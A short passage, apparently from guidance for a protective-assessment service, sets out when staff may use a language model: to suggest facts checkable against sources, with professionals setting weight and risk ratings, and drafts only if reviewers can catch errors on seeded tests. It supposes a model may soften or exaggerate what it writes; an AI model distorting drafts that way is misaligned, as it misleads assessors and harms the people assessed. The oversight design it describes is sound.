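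A service can also set different rules for different tasks. A model could search a long file and suggest facts for the list, because a person can check each suggestion against its source. The professional should decide how much weight each fact gets and set the risk rating. A service should let a model write drafts only if its reviewers have shown, on drafts with planted errors, that they can find what the model softened or exaggerated. If staff don't have time to check drafts for these changes, the service has good reason to forbid model-written drafts in protective assessments.
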